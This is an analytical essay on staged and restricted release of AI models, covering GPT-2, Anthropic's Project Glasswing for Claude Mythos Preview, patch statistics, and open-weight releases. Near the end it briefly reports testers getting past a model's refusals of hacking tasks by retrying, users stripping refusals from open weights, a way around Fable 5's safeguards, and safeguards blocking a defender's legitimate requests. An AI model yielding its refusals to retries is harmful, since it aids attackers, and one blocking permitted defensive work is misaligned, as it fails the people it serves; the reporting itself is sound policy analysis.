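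Many harms can't be repaired this way. Computer security researchers often favour disclosing flaws because developers can then fix them. In a 2020 paper on whether publishing AI research reduces misuse, Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe argue that AI researchers can't assume the balance between helping attackers and helping defenders is the same in their own field. That balance depends on whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway and can apply it, and on whether defenders can find a solution and spread it. By this test, three extra months were unlikely to do much against fake news articles, because a software update can't make readers harder to fool.

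Gokaslan and colleagues argue that if two inexperienced students could rebuild GPT-2, an overwhelming number of other people could too, so withholding it mostly deprived those who wanted to study it or build defences. They add that large language models were the best tools for detecting text from similar models. OpenAI would reply that it had foreseen replication and wanted to limit the initial number of groups able to do it. The record partly supports OpenAI. A spammer in 2019 couldn't easily get $50,000 of free computing, and most of the groups with the means kept their models private. But the delay lasted only until one group released its model.

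In *GPT-2 five years later*, Willison (2024) says that by 2024 anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class for around $20. He was commenting on an essay by Jack Clark, who had worked at OpenAI during the release. In hindsight, Clark thinks people can be right about what AI will make possible and still be wrong about when. Misjudging the timing is a serious problem for staged release, because a delay in 2019 could only prevent misuse that would otherwise have happened in 2019, when machine-written text was not yet good enough to be of much use to spammers.

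Critics also object that staging lets a company choose who gets a powerful tool first. Solaiman describes a tension between limiting harm and concentrating power, since the companies able to build the largest models would also decide who may examine them. Private access for researchers, which OpenAI gave its four partners, addresses the complaint about lost research but leaves the company in control of access. A researcher who publishes embarrassing results may worry about being left out next time. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposes that a neutral "staged release board" choose the early users. This would reduce favouritism, though people the board didn't choose would still have to wait.

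### Nine weeks with Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic faced a problem closer to the software case in April 2026. Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was unusually good at finding flaws in software and turning them into attacks. On 7 April the company gave it to a restricted group of organisations so that the industry could prepare. The programme, called Project Glasswing, began with about 50 partners. Willison (2026) defended the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary*. On 9 June, 63 days after the restricted release, Anthropic launched a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use.

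By 22 May, the partners and Anthropic had identified more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model in an earlier version.

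Repairs were much slower in open-source software, where many maintainers are volunteers. Anthropic gave figures for its scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects.

| High- or critical-severity flaws in open-source projects, 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---:|
| Found, by the model's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by people, mostly outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Confirmed by them as serious | 1,094 |
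| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Known to be patched | 75 |

Maintainers had patched about 14 per cent of the reported flaws. Some asked Anthropic to slow down. A patch took two weeks on average, and users then had to install it. Developers usually get 90 days before anyone publishes a flaw, so even a flaw reported on the first day of Glasswing would have been within that period when Fable 5 came out. Anthropic expected many more patches before the deadline and thought it had missed some that maintainers had made without announcing them.

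The security expert Schneier is harsher in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*. He notes that almost none of the flaws had been patched, objects to Anthropic withholding the details, and rejects the common view that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic had reasons to withhold details of flaws that attackers could still use, but doing so meant outsiders couldn't check most of its totals.

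The number of patches may depend more on who does the patching than on how much time they have. Companies using Claude Security, a product built on a model that any business customer could buy, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes this to companies repairing their own code instead of waiting for volunteers. The two figures cover different kinds of flaws, but they give critics of restricted access a good argument, because defenders with an ordinary model and control of their own code made many more repairs. Supporters can answer that the same companies would have found more serious flaws with Mythos.

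Early access was also very unequal. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations on 2 June and acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need such tools. Most defenders, like most attackers, therefore did not have the model. They benefited only if somebody else repaired the software they used.

On the same day, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards good enough for a general release of Mythos-level hacking ability. A week later, it released Fable 5 without that ability. The model sends questions about cybersecurity and biology to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The nine-week interval is therefore the delay only for the model's other abilities. For hacking,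 T had not ended, and Anthropic continued to restrict a version without some of the safeguards.

R is harder to determine. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports the sceptics' point that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 equalled Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks. UK AISI recorded unusually large jumps from both models in April, so by that measure R was a few weeks at most. Epoch's review found that Mythos had made a real jump in exploiting flaws, but that its practical gain in finding them was unclear. GPT-5.5 was also hosted, so OpenAI could monitor it. For an attacker who wants no monitoring, R ends when somebody publishes comparable weights or offers a service without safeguards. Anthropic expected many companies to have models of this class within six to 12 months of June.

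UK AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders. It estimates the lag at four to seven months, which, counted from April, would end between August and November 2026, but it warned that open models might not repeat April's jump on the same schedule. Nine weeks of Glasswing took up about 30% to 50% of that time, and as many as 455 of the 530 reported open-source flaws were still unpatched after the first six weeks.

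### Can a release be taken back?

How fast a release spreads has little effect on how much use a delay eventually prevents, but it greatly affects whether a developer can successfully withdraw the release. Suppose one in every thousand people who download a model would repost it after it was withdrawn. If the developer withdraws it after 100 downloads, the chance that nobody reposts it is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90 per cent. After 5,000 downloads, the chance is less than 1 per cent.

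Popular models pass that point almost immediately. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B averaged about 61,000 recorded downloads a day in its first week. Even if only one in ten of those downloads gave a new person a complete copy, more than 5,000 people had one within a day. Nobody could have discovered a new form of misuse, confirmed it and removed the files in that time.

Slow spread leaves more time to react but also makes misuse harder to notice. If investigators have a 5 per cent chance of spotting each incident, they have a 64 per cent chance of seeing at least one if 20 occur during a trial stage, but only a 23 per cent chance if five occur. Finding no misuse is therefore weak evidence of safety when few people have used the model, which is one reason to be careful with OpenAI's report that it saw no strong evidence of GPT-2 misuse.

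Once weights are public, their developer can't monitor users or ban them, and users can often remove a model's trained refusal of harmful requests. UK AISI didn't need to remove it when testing the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro. The model occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got past this by trying again a few times.

Chinese developers of open models have begun to offer a model as a hosted service for a short time before publishing its weights, which can't be undone. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI tested its hacking ability in between, so 11 days was long enough for governments to measure that ability, but too short for anyone to fix much software.

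On 14 August, Z.ai announced that it would withhold the weights of its open model GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at hacking, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In that time it would test safeguards and give selected security partners access. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Gabriel Wagner of the research group Concordia AI believed no Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as a reason for such a delay before. Z.ai said its models had found 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects. Maintainers needed about two weeks on average to patch one serious flaw found by Mythos Preview, so a delay of that length would leave users no time to install the update.

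Z.ai released the weights as planned, under a licence with few conditions, and acknowledged that it could no longer control what people did with them. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary restrictions with the continuing ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before they can use the models best at hacking. By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 at reproducing known flaws. Barry instead estimates that it lagged closed models by six to seven months, which would put it level with those from early 2026, before Mythos Preview. The delay was short, but if Barry is right, the model was also less dangerous than Z.ai's figures suggested.

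Defenders were still under pressure in the autumn. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of critical flaws known as "Black October" as the moment when AI's risks to computer security began to materialise. Lambert also sees the strain on emergency security teams as a sign that the system was working, because more people were repairing software. Neither observation shows whether open or closed models were responsible.

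Developers can quickly switch off models they host. On the evening of 12 June, three days after Fable 5 launched, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company disabled both models for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and access returned the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

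No government order could have recalled a model with public weights, and the episode shows why some users prefer such models. Anthropic believed the government was responding to a narrow way around Fable 5's safeguards that had revealed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. Customers still lost the model for almost three weeks. Safeguards can also block individual requests from defenders. When Hugging Face investigated a break-in involving OpenAI's models, the safeguards on leading US models blocked its requests for help, according to Axios, and it used GLM-5.2 instead.
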